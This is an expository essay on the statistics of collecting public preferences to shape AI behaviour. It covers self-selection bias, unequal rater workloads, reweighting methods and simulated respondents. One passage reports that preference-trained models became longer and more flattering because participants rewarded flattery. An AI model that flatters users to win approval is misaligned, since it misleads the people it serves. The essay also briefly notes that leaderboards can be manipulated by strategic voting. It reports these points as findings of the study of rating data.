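*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. It treats each rating as the sum of three parts: how people in general see the text, how the rater's background shifts that view, and everything else about the rater. In three datasets, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in ratings of the same text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

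The "everything else" is large, but it tends to cancel out in averages. If its variance is σ² and the raters judge independently, it adds σ²/n to the expected squared error when researchers predict the average of n ratings. With 100 raters, it adds a hundredth of what it adds with one. Differences due to background do not shrink this way, so they become easier to see as more ratings are averaged.

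Suppose 55% of group A and 45% of group B want a model to give a neutral answer about abortion, and everyone else wants it to give a verdict. Someone who knows only a rater's group can guess their preference correctly 55% of the time, barely better than chance. If the groups are equally large, group membership explains 1% of the variation in preferences. But the majority of a randomly chosen panel of 101 people from group A would favour the neutral answer about 84% of the time, and with a panel of 1,001 this would happen more than 99.9% of the time.

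Now suppose the public is 40% group A and 60% group B. Overall, 51% of people want a verdict. If a company recruits a panel that is 60% group A, we can expect 51% of its members to want the neutral answer, which reverses the result. A larger panel with the same imbalance would get the wrong result more reliably. Training on individual ratings has the same weakness, because a reward model also combines the judgments of many people.

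The make-up of a panel can change which side wins only if the choice is close. If 75% of group A and 65% of group B wanted the neutral answer, it would be the majority view in any mixture of the two, and the make-up of the panel would affect only the size of the majority. A figure like 6.2% can also sound smaller than it is. With two equal groups and an evenly divided public, it would mean that about 62% of one group and 38% of the other wanted the neutral answer.

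On many other matters, people seem to want much the same thing. In *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited 530 of the original PRISM participants back after two years to compare models without knowing which was which. A model trained on everyone's earlier ratings scored 4.33 points out of 100 higher than the model it was built from. A version that also adapted to each participant's own ratings scored only about 1.5 points higher than that. Adapting to individuals might have helped more if the method had had more ratings from each person.

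Some of those shared tastes are worrying. Both trained models gave longer and more flattering answers, and participants rated flattering answers higher even after the researchers controlled for length. A perfectly balanced panel will also reward flattery if most people do.

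## What goes wrong when contributors choose themselves?

Most of the contributors described so far decided for themselves whether to take part. If that decision is connected to their opinions, some views will be overrepresented in the data. Recruiting more volunteers does little to correct this. Contributors often decide how much work to do as well, so a few can supply most of the answers. This is a separate problem, because unequal participation can distort the results even when the group is perfectly representative.

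### Why a huge sample can be worth very little

Consider again how a model should answer a question about abortion. Give every adult in a country a number G, which is 1 if they prefer the neutral answer and 0 if they don't. Give them a second number R, which is 1 if they take part in the consultation and 0 if they stay away. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, used numbers like these to derive an exact formula for the error in a sample's average:

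1. The average of R across the population is f, the share of people who take part.
2. Among participants, the share who prefer the neutral answer is the population average of R × G, divided by f.
3. The true share is the average of G. Subtracting it from the participants' share leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f.
4. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Because R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing this by f gives √((1 − f)/f).

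The result is:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between taking part and preferring the neutral answer, and σ is the standard deviation of G, which is largest (0.5) when opinion is evenly split. The formula holds however participants entered the sample, as long as their recorded answers are genuine.

Suppose the country has 230 million adults who are evenly divided, and 2.3 million of them volunteer. Then f is 0.01 and the square root is about 9.95. If ρ is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points, and the company will conclude that 52.5% of adults prefer the neutral answer. A simple random sample of about 400 people has a standard error of the same size, so the effective sample size of the 2.3 million volunteers is about 400.

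In this example, the correlation would be only 0.005 if 105 in every 10,000 people who prefer the neutral answer took part, compared with 95 in every 10,000 of everyone else. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for Donald Trump's supporters in a large survey before the 2016 US election. It was negative because they were slightly less likely than others to take part and report their preference.

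The usual formula gives 2.3 million people a margin of error of about 0.06 points, but the real error is 2.5 points, nearly 40 times as large. A panel of 1,000 volunteers with the same skew in who takes part would also be off by 2.5 points on average, but its 3.1-point margin would be wide enough to include that error. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

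More volunteers would help little. If the correlation stayed at 0.005, doubling their number to 4.6 million would raise the effective sample size only to about 800. Random selection does much better because it keeps the correlation close to zero. In a population of this size, a random draw typically produces a correlation of around 0.00005, about a hundredth of the one in the example.

A company cannot measure ρ from its own data, because the data cover only people who took part. It would need to get the true answer from another source, which would make the volunteers' answers largely unnecessary.

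### A test against a known answer

Statisticians had a rare chance to check large surveys about COVID-19 vaccination, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was counting the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with three online surveys that asked American adults whether they had been vaccinated.

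| Survey | Typical number of responses | How people were reached | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Facebook news feed | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Text message and email | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Panel recruited by post | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's effective sample size for estimating the vaccination rate in April 2021 was less than 10.

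All of these surveys chose whom to invite rather than openly calling for volunteers. Facebook invited a random selection of its active users, and the Census Bureau drew households at random from those it could contact by phone or email. Much of the error probably arose when people decided whether to respond. The Facebook survey had far too few people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated. But education can't be the whole explanation, because the Census Bureau adjusted for education and race and its vaccination estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Ipsos recruited more carefully, and gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none.

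Small surveys are not necessarily accurate. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the official figure.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, defends the Facebook survey. It argues that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose, and that for deciding which areas need resources, this one was worth thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. The criticism of the figure of 10 is fair, since that figure applies to one question at one time. But the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, so it was not a safe guide to that trend either. The problem has also appeared in India, where a survey with about 25,000 responses was less accurate on vaccination than one with about 2,700, according to *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using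 vaccination data* (2023).

Bradley and colleagues could expose these errors because there was an official count of doses. No such count exists for how people want a model to answer questions about abortion, so a similar error in a consultation on AI could easily go unnoticed.

### When a few people do most of the work

Suppose a company has 100 raters who are a random sample of the public. Five of them do 1,000 comparisons each, and the other 95 do 20 each. The five supply 5,000 of the 6,900 comparisons, or 72%.

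When some people in a sample count more than others, survey statisticians calculate the effective number of people as n/(1 + CV²), where n is the actual number and CV is the standard deviation of their weights divided by the average weight. Bradley and colleagues also use this formula. If each rater's weight is the number of comparisons they did, CV² is about 9.6 and the effective number of raters is about 9.5. On a question that divides the public evenly, the margin of error would be about 32 points, compared with 10 points for 100 equally active raters.

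This calculation assumes that each rater has a settled preference, so further comparisons on the same question only repeat it. That is too pessimistic for matters on which almost everyone agrees, such as which of two summaries is easier to read. It is more realistic for contested questions, where extra work by the keenest raters lowers the effective number. If the five had each done 10,000 comparisons, it would fall to about 5.4. If the company had instead stopped everyone at 100, it would have only 2,400 comparisons, but the effective number would be about 65.

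The example is realistic, since roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data early in Anthropic's project. Participation on public websites can be very unequal too. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on model answers, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the 1.26 million votes studied in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). Even if votes were spread equally within that 1% and equally among everyone else, the effective number of voters would be 18% of the actual number.

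But 18% of nearly 400,000 voters is still about 73,000, enough for a small margin of error. (The site identifies voters by network address, so these numbers only approximate the number of people.) Unequal participation does the most harm in small pools like Anthropic's, and on a popular public website it matters less than who the visitors are.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes failed and someone was bound to die. In one scenario, the car could carry on and kill three elderly pedestrians or swerve and kill its three passengers, one of them a boy. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, and suggested that the results could contribute to principles for machine ethics.

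About 2.3 million people took part. They could play as many sessions of 13 scenarios as they liked, but averaged only about 17 decisions each. Awad and colleagues left confidence intervals out of the main results because the large sample made them too narrow to matter. However, those intervals accounted only for random error, not for any bias from visitors choosing to take part.

Meng's formula gives a rough estimate of how large that effect could be. If the world has about 5 billion adults, less than 0.05% of them took part. A correlation of 0.005 between visiting the site and favouring a particular choice would then shift an evenly divided result by about 12 points. The correlation would be that large if people who favoured the choice were about 1.6 times as likely to visit as people who opposed it, which is quite plausible for a website about self-driving cars.

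An error of that size could easily reverse a weak preference, such as the one for sparing pedestrians over passengers. It would not reverse the strongest results. When the choice was between young and old characters, for example, visitors spared the young roughly three times out of four.

Two findings by Awad and colleagues support the broad pattern. None of the nine preferences they studied reversed when they compared visitors by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion. Countries that were culturally closer to the United States, according to the separate World Values Survey, also tended to give answers closer to those from the United States. However, only about a fifth of participants filled in the optional questionnaire on their backgrounds. It also asked about attitudes to machine intelligence, which may well have affected who visited the site, but the paper did not use those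 answers.

A better sample would not have solved every problem. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argue that visitors seemed to want cars to value some lives above others because the scenarios forced them to choose between two groups. When Bigman and Gray asked in a different way, the results challenged the conclusion that people want cars to value lives unequally.

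### Who volunteers to judge AI?

People who like AI are more likely to volunteer for a project about it. In 2023 OpenAI gave $100,000 each to ten teams to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that some teams found their online recruits leaned optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be more enthusiastic about how models behaved in general. The same attitude affects both whether people take part and how they answer, which is the correlation in Meng's formula. It is also hard to correct afterwards, because censuses don't record people's attitudes to AI.

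Most of the teams had serious trouble reaching people with poor access to technology. Even when people took part, their views could be hard to record. A team from Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, struggled to transcribe its online and in-person discussions because speech-recognition software worked badly in languages such as Tagalog.

Many teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. OpenAI suggests that companies may need to consult people more frequently. But when participants choose themselves, the results could also change because different people took part.

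Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is probably the most influential place where volunteers judge AI. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site uses the votes to rank models publicly. The votes are also value inputs, since LMArena, the company behind the site, says they have changed how developers train models and which models developers release.

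The site's founders wrote in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that they expected most of its users to be hobbyists and researchers. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, likewise describes them as researchers, engineers and technically minded early adopters. Mathematics and coding made up 21% of the English-language votes he studied from 2024 and 2025. On ChatGPT, such requests fell from 12% to 5.1% of conversations over roughly the same period. Caoui thinks the mix of topics is the lesser problem, because researchers can adjust for it. He also points out that these heavy users account for a real share of the market. Companies therefore have good reason to care what these users think, but not to treat them as representative of the public.

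France's government runs a similar site with the same problem. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that its users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that publicising the site through schools and institutions has reinforced this. It also warns that visitors may type short prompts to test the models instead of asking for help they need.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States, balanced by age, ethnicity and politics, for *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, to find out whether a broader group would choose differently. Age made the most difference. A model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, so a voting site used mainly by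 young Americans might have ranked a different model first.

Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because many of the 28 models were nearly tied. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, the platform that supplied the participants, so they have an interest in showing that such panels are needed. The panel was balanced, but its members had volunteered to join Prolific.

Volunteers' standards can also change. Chen and colleagues compared votes on the same pairs of unchanged models between May 2023 and August 2024, and found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Newcomers were harsher than earlier newcomers, even on their first recorded vote. Returning voters also became harsher, so a fixed group of raters would not have prevented the change. The change hardly affected which model people preferred. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes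 that picked a winner stayed flat. Self-selected voters may therefore be more dependable for comparing two answers than for deciding whether either is good enough.

### Open consultations

Polis is an online tool that lets people vote on short statements and add their own. In an open consultation, anyone with the link can join, so the participants are people who heard about it and cared enough to respond. (Anthropic avoided this by inviting a recruited panel.) Each participant votes only once on a statement, so enthusiasts can't dominate a single vote the way five raters can dominate a training set, but they can still write most of the statements.

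A 2023 consultation for OpenAI shows how much influence the people who write the statements can have. It used a similar tool, All Our Ideas, on which participants choose between pairs of statements about making AI safe. According to Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), 1,000 demographically representative Americans took part and added 44 of the final 136 statements, including the five most popular. This is a strong argument for letting participants write their own statements, since the organisers had missed what mattered most to the group. But probably no more than a few dozen people wrote those 44 statements, and these people, who set much of the agenda, may not have been representative even though the voters were.

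### Campaigns and fake participants

An organised campaign creates self-selection on purpose. Suppose 1,000 people respond to an open consultation, and 520 want the model to give a verdict on abortion while 480 want a neutral answer. If a campaign group persuades 50 of its members to vote for the neutral answer, that answer wins 530 to 520. Every vote comes from a real person with a sincere opinion, so the consultation's organisers have no obvious grounds for removing any.

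Close rankings are just as easy to upset. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes research at MIT and IBM in which removing 0.003% of the votes changed the top-ranked model. A campaigner cannot delete other people's votes, but could have a similar effect by adding a few in a close contest.

Arena tries to prevent manipulation by limiting votes from each network address, testing whether visitors are human and looking for malicious users. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) acknowledges these efforts but cites research suggesting that strategic voting can still inflate a model's rank. It adds that Arena tells developers when their models enter testing and under what alias, which could make manipulation easier. It does not investigate whether anyone has done this.

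Paid panels are harder for a campaign to flood, because the platform controls who gets each task. But payment gives people a reason to finish quickly, and a member can now ask a language model to do the work. Meng's formula does not cover this case, because the answer no longer comes from anyone in the population. Quotas don't help either, because a 60-year-old woman who hands her task to a model still counts towards the quotas for her age and sex.

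A few such answers could decide a close question. Suppose 51% of a panel want a verdict and 49% want the neutral answer. If 5% of each side use a model that always picks the neutral answer, support for it rises to about 51.6%. A company that trained on these answers would be teaching its model to copy another model's answers.

Checks for careless work are unlikely to catch participants who use AI to write their messages. Petrova and colleagues used a small language model to watch for one-word replies, repeated pasting and other signs of low effort, and removed participants after three warnings. They lost less than 1.6% of their sample. This suggests that few participants were careless, but it doesn't measure how many used AI, because a language model can easily write long, attentive messages that would pass the same check.

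## Can reweighting repair an unbalanced pool?

A company that has collected answers from an unbalanced pool can still give more weight to answers from underrepresented groups, so that each group has the influence it would have had in a balanced sample. Pollsters rely heavily on this technique and can check how well it works against election results and official statistics.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people vote on a rule that a model should set out the main positions on abortion without taking a side. Of the 800 voters under 45, 70% support the rule, but only 40% of the 200 voters aged 45 or over do. Overall, 64% support it.

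In the target population, however, 45% of people are under 45 and 55% are older. Post-stratification takes the average answer in each group and combines the groups in their true proportions:

estimate = Σ Nⱼȳⱼ / Σ Nⱼ

Here Nⱼ is the number of people in group j in the target population, and ȳⱼ is the average answer of that group's members in the pool. The estimate is 0.45 × 70% + 0.55 × 40%, or 53.5%.

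The company can get the same result by weighting each vote by the voter's group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. Younger voters get a weight of 0.45/0.80, or 0.5625, and older voters get 0.55/0.20, or 2.75. Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, just as unequal workloads do among raters. The effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², or about 566, so the margin of error grows from 3.1 points to 4.1. A result of 53.5% is therefore too close to an even split to show which side has the majority.

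Post-stratification also assumes that within each group, the people who took part think like the people who didn't. Suppose older supporters of the rule were twice as likely to join the pool as older opponents. Then 40% support among older voters would mean only 25% support among all older people, and true support overall would be 0.45 × 70% + 0.55 × 25%, or 45.25%. Weighting would have cut the error from 18.75 points to 8.25, but the company would still announce a majority for a rule that most people don't support. In Meng's formula, taking part would still be correlated with opinion inside the older group, and the company couldn't detect this from the 1,000 votes.

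### Weighting on many characteristics

Dividing people more finely makes it easier to believe that each group in the pool resembles the same group in the population. Older graduates in an online pool are probably more like other older graduates than like older people in general. But if a company divides its pool by age, education, religion and region, it may not know how many people in the population have each combination, and many combinations will have hardly anyone in the pool.

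Raking gets round the first problem, because it needs only the population totals for each characteristic:

1. Give everyone a weight of 1.
2. For the first characteristic, multiply each person's weight by their category's share of the population, divided by its current share of the weighted pool.
3. Do the same for each of the other characteristics.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the totals match.

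The company has to repeat the corrections because each one upsets the earlier ones. Suppose 600 of the 800 voters under 45 and 100 of the 200 older voters are graduates, while 35% of the population are. After the company weights by age, graduates still make up 61% of the weighted pool. Correcting that reduces the under-45s' share of the pool from 45% to 38%, so the company has to adjust for age again.

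Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) helps with sparse combinations. It replaces each group's average answer with a prediction from a model fitted to the whole pool:

P(support) = logit⁻¹(α + a_age + a_education + a_religion + …)

The function logit⁻¹(x) is 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. The baseline is α, and each a raises or lowers it for one category, such as people aged 45 or over. The model treats the terms for each characteristic as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, whose spread it estimates from the data. This pulls the estimates for small categories towards the average. If a religion has three members in the pool and all three support the rule, the model will predict above-average support among its followers, but not 100%. The company then post-stratifies as before, with these predictions in place of ȳⱼ.

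Raking and MRP also depend on participants thinking like similar people who stayed away.

### The Xbox poll

MRP's most impressive result comes from a poll on Microsoft's Xbox games console before the 2012 US presidential election. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) used answers from 345,858 people who chose to take part. Participants were 93% male and 65% under 30, while voters were 47% male and 19% under 30. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

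Wang and colleagues divided the electorate into 176,256 groups, using every combination of sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008. That left about two participants per group, far too few for simple averages, so they used MRP. The usual population survey doesn't record party, so they took the group sizes from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008. Their estimate of Barack Obama's support on the day before the 2012 election was within 0.6 percentage points of his actual share. The estimate was also close for women aged 65 and over, who are not typical Xbox players. It put his support among them at 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll.

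The choice of characteristics probably explains much of this success. People who belonged to the same party and had voted for the same candidate in 2008 were likely to vote alike in 2012, whether or not they owned an Xbox. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* also treats strongly predictive characteristics as a basic requirement for MRP. Nobody has found an equally good predictor of how people want a model to answer questions about abortion.

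Wang and colleagues also published their estimates after the election, although they used only population data available beforehand. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015), which shares an author with the Xbox study, concedes that this kind of sampling "lacks a theoretical foundation" and that its standard errors have no clear statistical meaning.

### How weighted samples compare with known answers

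One election cannot show how weighting performs on other subjects. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* compared over 30,000 opt-in interviews from 2016 with 24 figures from high-quality government surveys. The average bias was 8.4 points before weighting, and no method Pew tested got it below 6 points, a reduction of only about 30% at best. Pew tested raking and two alternatives, but not MRP.

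The choice of characteristics mattered much more than the choice of method. When Pew added political characteristics, such as party and voter registration, to the usual demographic ones, the average bias fell by a further 1.4 points. Replacing raking with more complex methods never reduced the bias by more than 0.3 points. Adding the political characteristics also lowered estimated support for the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health care law, from a 51% majority to 46%.

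Better recruitment reduced error more than better weighting did. In 2021 Pew Research Center applied the same weighting to six samples of about 5,000 Americans each, three from opt-in sources and three from panels recruited from random samples of home addresses. *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports an average error of 5.8 percentage points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the others. The opt-in samples' average error rose to about 11 points for Hispanic adults and for people under 30.

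Many of those errors seem to come from people who made little effort to answer truthfully. In the opt-in samples, 19% of Hispanic respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1 to 2% in the address-based panels. Weighting can make this worse because it gives more weight to everyone in a scarce group, including its fake members. In the worked example, 30 fake older voters would make up 3% of the pool but more than 8% of the weighted result.

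Such answers can be very misleading, as a recent British case shows. The Bible Society had reported that monthly churchgoing in England and Wales rose from 8% in 2018 to 12% in 2024. It withdrew the report after the polling company YouGov found fraudulent responses in demographic groups that the survey had emphasised, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. NatCen's *No revival in sight* puts attendance below its pre-pandemic level.

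Weighted opt-in panels can be nearly as accurate as randomly recruited ones. In *Evaluating probability and nonprobability online panels*, Vehovar and Čehovin (2026) compared 1,034 survey items in Slovenia with traditional surveys that had response rates above 50%. The median error was 16% of the true figure for an opt-in panel and 14% for a randomly recruited one. By the same measure, Pew's American samples were off by 29% for opt-in panels and 12% for random ones. A company's results may therefore depend heavily on which panel it uses.

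### When a demographically balanced sample is still skewed

The Cooperative Election Study, a large American academic survey, tries to balance its sample before weighting it. For each person in a target sample based on census data, it selects the most similar available member of YouGov's panel. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) found that the 2024 sample still had too few Trump voters in every state. The 4,222 respondents in Texas were about as useful for estimating Trump's vote as a random sample of 19.

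MRP didn't solve the problem either. In *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data*, Metrick and Wang (2026) used it to adjust the same survey for age, gender, race, education and each area's past vote. Their estimates of the Republican share were still too low by 16 to 18 points on average in both 2020 and 2024. Unlike the Xbox study's model, theirs did not include each person's own party or past vote. They calculated that in 2020 a Republican voter's odds of entering the sample were about 0.6 times a Democratic voter's, which would make an evenly divided district look 37.5% Republican. The survey's own weights accounted for only about 62% of this imbalance, measured in log-odds.

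Metrick and Wang could correct much of the error because they knew the result of the 2020 election. They applied this formula to each district's estimate, θ:

logit θ′ = (logit θ − b) / (1 − λ)

The first number, b, shifts all the estimates. The second, λ, spreads them out because MRP had pulled them too close together. The 2020 results gave b = −0.752 and λ = 0.275, which would turn an estimate of 35% Republican into about 55%. When Metrick and Wang applied the same numbers to 2024, the typical error was about 4 points.

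A company consulting people about AI has no such result. It could ask contributors questions with known answers and check the weighted results against them, but passing that test would not guarantee accuracy on other questions. Pew's address-based panels were accurate on most subjects, yet all three overestimated voter turnout by 8 or 9 points.

### Bias, variance and trimming

Estimates can be wrong because they consistently miss in one direction (bias) or because they vary by chance from sample to sample (variance). When Pew increased its weighted opt-in samples from 2,000 people to 8,000, the margin of error fell from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average bias stayed at 6.3 points.

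Weighting usually reduces bias but increases variance, and a few very large weights can add so much variance that the estimate gets worse overall. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population but has only two members in a pool of 1,000. Each of them gets a weight of 50, and the effective sample size falls to about 172. If one of them changed their answer, the overall result would move by five percentage points.

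Survey researchers often trim such weights by setting a maximum. With a limit of 5, the effective sample size would rise to about 961, but the minority would count for only 1.1% of the result. If its support for the rule were 20 points lower than everyone else's, trimming would bias the result by about 1.8 points. Statisticians compare the two options by their mean squared error, the variance plus the square of the bias. On a question that divides people evenly, trimming would reduce the typical error (the square root of that figure) from about 3.8 points to 2.4.

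In the original example, trimming would do more harm than good. Reducing the older voters' weight from 2.75 to 2 would narrow the margin of error by only 0.4 points, but it would move the estimate from 53.5% to 55.9%. Trimming also takes influence away from the people whom weighting was supposed to help, an effect that the mean squared error doesn't measure. Recruiting more of them would reduce both kinds of error.

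### Weights in preference training

In preference training, the weights go into the loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the raters' choices and that training tries to reduce. For a single comparison, the DPO loss is:

ℓ = −ln σ(β × m)

Here m is the preferred answer's gain in log-probability over the frozen reference copy, minus the rejected answer's gain. The function σ is logit⁻¹, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to m.

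Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, combine the losses like this:

L = Σᵢ wᵢ × (average loss on rater i's comparisons) / Σᵢ wᵢ

The formula uses each rater's average, so someone who does 1,000 comparisons has the same influence as an equally weighted rater who does 20. Sana and colleagues base the weights on each rater's chance of selection in a lottery, but post-stratification weights would also fit the formula.

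Weighted training can still teach a model the wrong preference. Suppose raters choose between a neutral answer on abortion and one that takes a side, and they divide by age as the 1,000 voters did. Without weights, the best-fitting reward scores would put the neutral answer ahead by ln(0.64/0.36), or 0.58. Weights would reduce its lead to 0.14. If true support for the neutral answer were 45.25%, it should be behind by 0.19.

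Weights can also make training less stable. If an older rater did 20 comparisons and a younger one did 1,000, each of the older rater's comparisons would count about 244 times as much. Models learn from small batches of comparisons, and one heavily weighted comparison could dominate a batch. Sana and colleagues divide each batch's loss by its total weight to keep updates similar in scale, and suggest clipping weights when a few are very large. Weights also can't make up for missing judgments. If no older rater compared answers about abortion, the model will learn nothing about the topic from that group.

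### Estimating shares without demographic labels

Demographic weighting is impossible when a dataset contains no information about its raters. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) group raters by their favourite answer and try to estimate the size of each group using only the raters' comparisons between answers. Raters whose favourite is a neutral answer, for example, will choose it over any alternative, so their share of the pool cannot exceed the smallest share that answer receives in any comparison.

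Suppose a model could respond with a neutral answer, a verdict or a question about why the user is asking. Raters prefer the neutral answer to the verdict by 60% to 40% and to the question by 70% to 30%, and they prefer the verdict to the question by 55% to 45%. The verdict can be the favourite of at most 40% of raters and the question of at most 30%, because the rest prefer the neutral answer. The neutral answer must therefore be the favourite of at least 30%. It can be the favourite of at most 60%, because the other 40% prefer the verdict to it. Different sets of rankings could put its share anywhere in that range and still produce the same comparisons.

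Kim and colleagues use these possible shares to train a model that gives each answer roughly in proportion to its support. Under standard preference training, if nothing limited how far the model could change, it would always give the most popular answer, even if that answer led by only 51% to 49%. Their method makes better use of disagreement among raters but does not repair an unbalanced pool, because the shares describe the people who supplied the comparisons. If 80% of those people are under 45, younger people's favourites will still have too much influence.

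### Can language models stand in for missing people?

Some researchers use language models to simulate survey respondents, a method known as silicon sampling. In an early study, Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 descriptions of real people from an American election survey. GPT-3's simulated answers correlated with the human ones at 0.90 to 0.94, according to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026).

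Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measured how many randomly chosen people a model could replace. They divided the variance of one person's answer by the model's average squared error. For example, if 60% of people support a rule, the variance summed over yes and no is 0.48. A model that predicts 50% has a squared error of 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. If that were its average squared error, the model could replace 0.48 / 0.02, or 24, people.

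The sixteen models tested included some of the strongest available in late 2026. On 961 questions from older surveys, each model was worth between 6 and 23 people. On polls conducted after the models' training, each was worth between 7 and 49. All sixteen combined were worth only 25 people on the older surveys, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time.

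Models also tend to be least accurate about the people most likely to be missing from a company's pool. In surveys such as Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, which cover populations with less presence online, even the best model provided only as much information as surveying 13 to 17 people. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes a Singaporean study in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian people, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

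Adding real answers to a model's prompt helps considerably. The strongest model estimated a demographic or political group's views as well as a survey of 27 group members would, and as well as a survey of 163 when its prompt included the result for the whole population. However, the population and group results came from the same poll, so the test could not detect any errors they shared. A company with an unbalanced pool would have to give the model that pool's overall result, which might already be wrong.

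Simulations reproduce a group's overall scores better than they reproduce individual preferences. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o, by then an old model, play the people who returned for PRISM-X. Its overall scores for the study's four models correlated with the human scores at 0.98 or higher. But it picked the same favourite as the person it was playing 32 to 40% of the time, while guessing would match 25% of the time. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. One version of the simulation also swapped the top two models, which were nearly tied among humans, so a simulation can correlate very closely with human scores and still be unreliable for close decisions.

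Simulated people also tend to be too alike. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites evidence that their answers vary less than real people's, which would understate disagreement on contested questions. The paper also describes a more successful approach, in which researchers interviewed each person for two hours and gave the interviews to a model. The model's predictions were 85% as accurate as using people's earlier answers to predict their later ones. But someone who won't join a pool is unlikely to agree to a two-hour interview, so the method works best for people already in the pool.

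## How are people chosen by lot?

Weighting corrects an unbalanced pool after people have given their answers. It is little use for a citizens' assembly, where members meet and argue, because a weight such as 2.75 can't be applied to one person's part in a discussion. Organisers therefore correct the imbalance earlier, by drawing a balanced panel by lot from volunteers. Choosing people for a public task by lottery is called sortition.

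### From 19,327 letters to 160 seats

In 2023 the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, set up a 160-member citizens' assembly on nutrition. It used a two-stage lottery, which is the usual method. Organisers first send invitations to a large random sample of the population, and those who accept form a pool. A second lottery then picks the panel from this pool, within quotas. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* puts the usual number of invitations at 10,000 to 30,000.

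*So funktioniert die Auslosung* (2023) explains how the Bundestag planned to fill the 160 seats of its citizens' assembly on nutrition. If 5% of people accepted, 3,200 letters would be enough, but the volunteers would include too many men, graduates and vegetarians. The Bundestag planned to send 20,000 letters so that even the groups least likely to reply would supply enough volunteers. It invited 19,327 people and 2,220 accepted, according to *Citizens' assembly on nutrition randomly selected* (2023).

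That response rate, 11.5%, was unusually high. In comparable German lotteries it had been between 2% and 8%, and *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) gives 2 to 5% as typical. So although the invitations are random, the pool is self-selected, because at least nine in ten of the people invited usually decline or don't reply.

Education shows the effect clearly. For a German assembly on democracy in 2019, organisers drew 4,362 people and 250 accepted. Bürgerrat Demokratie's *Losverfahren* lists 35% with a university degree, against a target of 18%, and 7% who left school with the most basic certificate, against a target of 30%. Some organisers try to recruit people from underrepresented groups. *Was für ein Zufall?* points out that recruiters for an earlier German assembly approached people in precarious circumstances directly, which made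 the selection only partly random.

For the nutrition assembly, the Bundestag set targets for federal state, size of town, age, gender, education and diet. Of the 160 seats, 33 were for people with neither a vocational qualification nor the right to enter university, and 19 were for vegetarians and vegans, to match their 12% share of the population. Software compiled 1,000 possible panels that met these targets, and the Bundestag's president drew one in public.

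### Reaching people through their towns

Sending letters to a random sample of people is easy in the Nordic countries, which have central population registers. Organisers in Britain and the United States write to households picked at random from postal lists, which miss some kinds of household more than others. In Germany, each town keeps its own register and organisers have to apply to each one separately, so they first draw a sample of towns.

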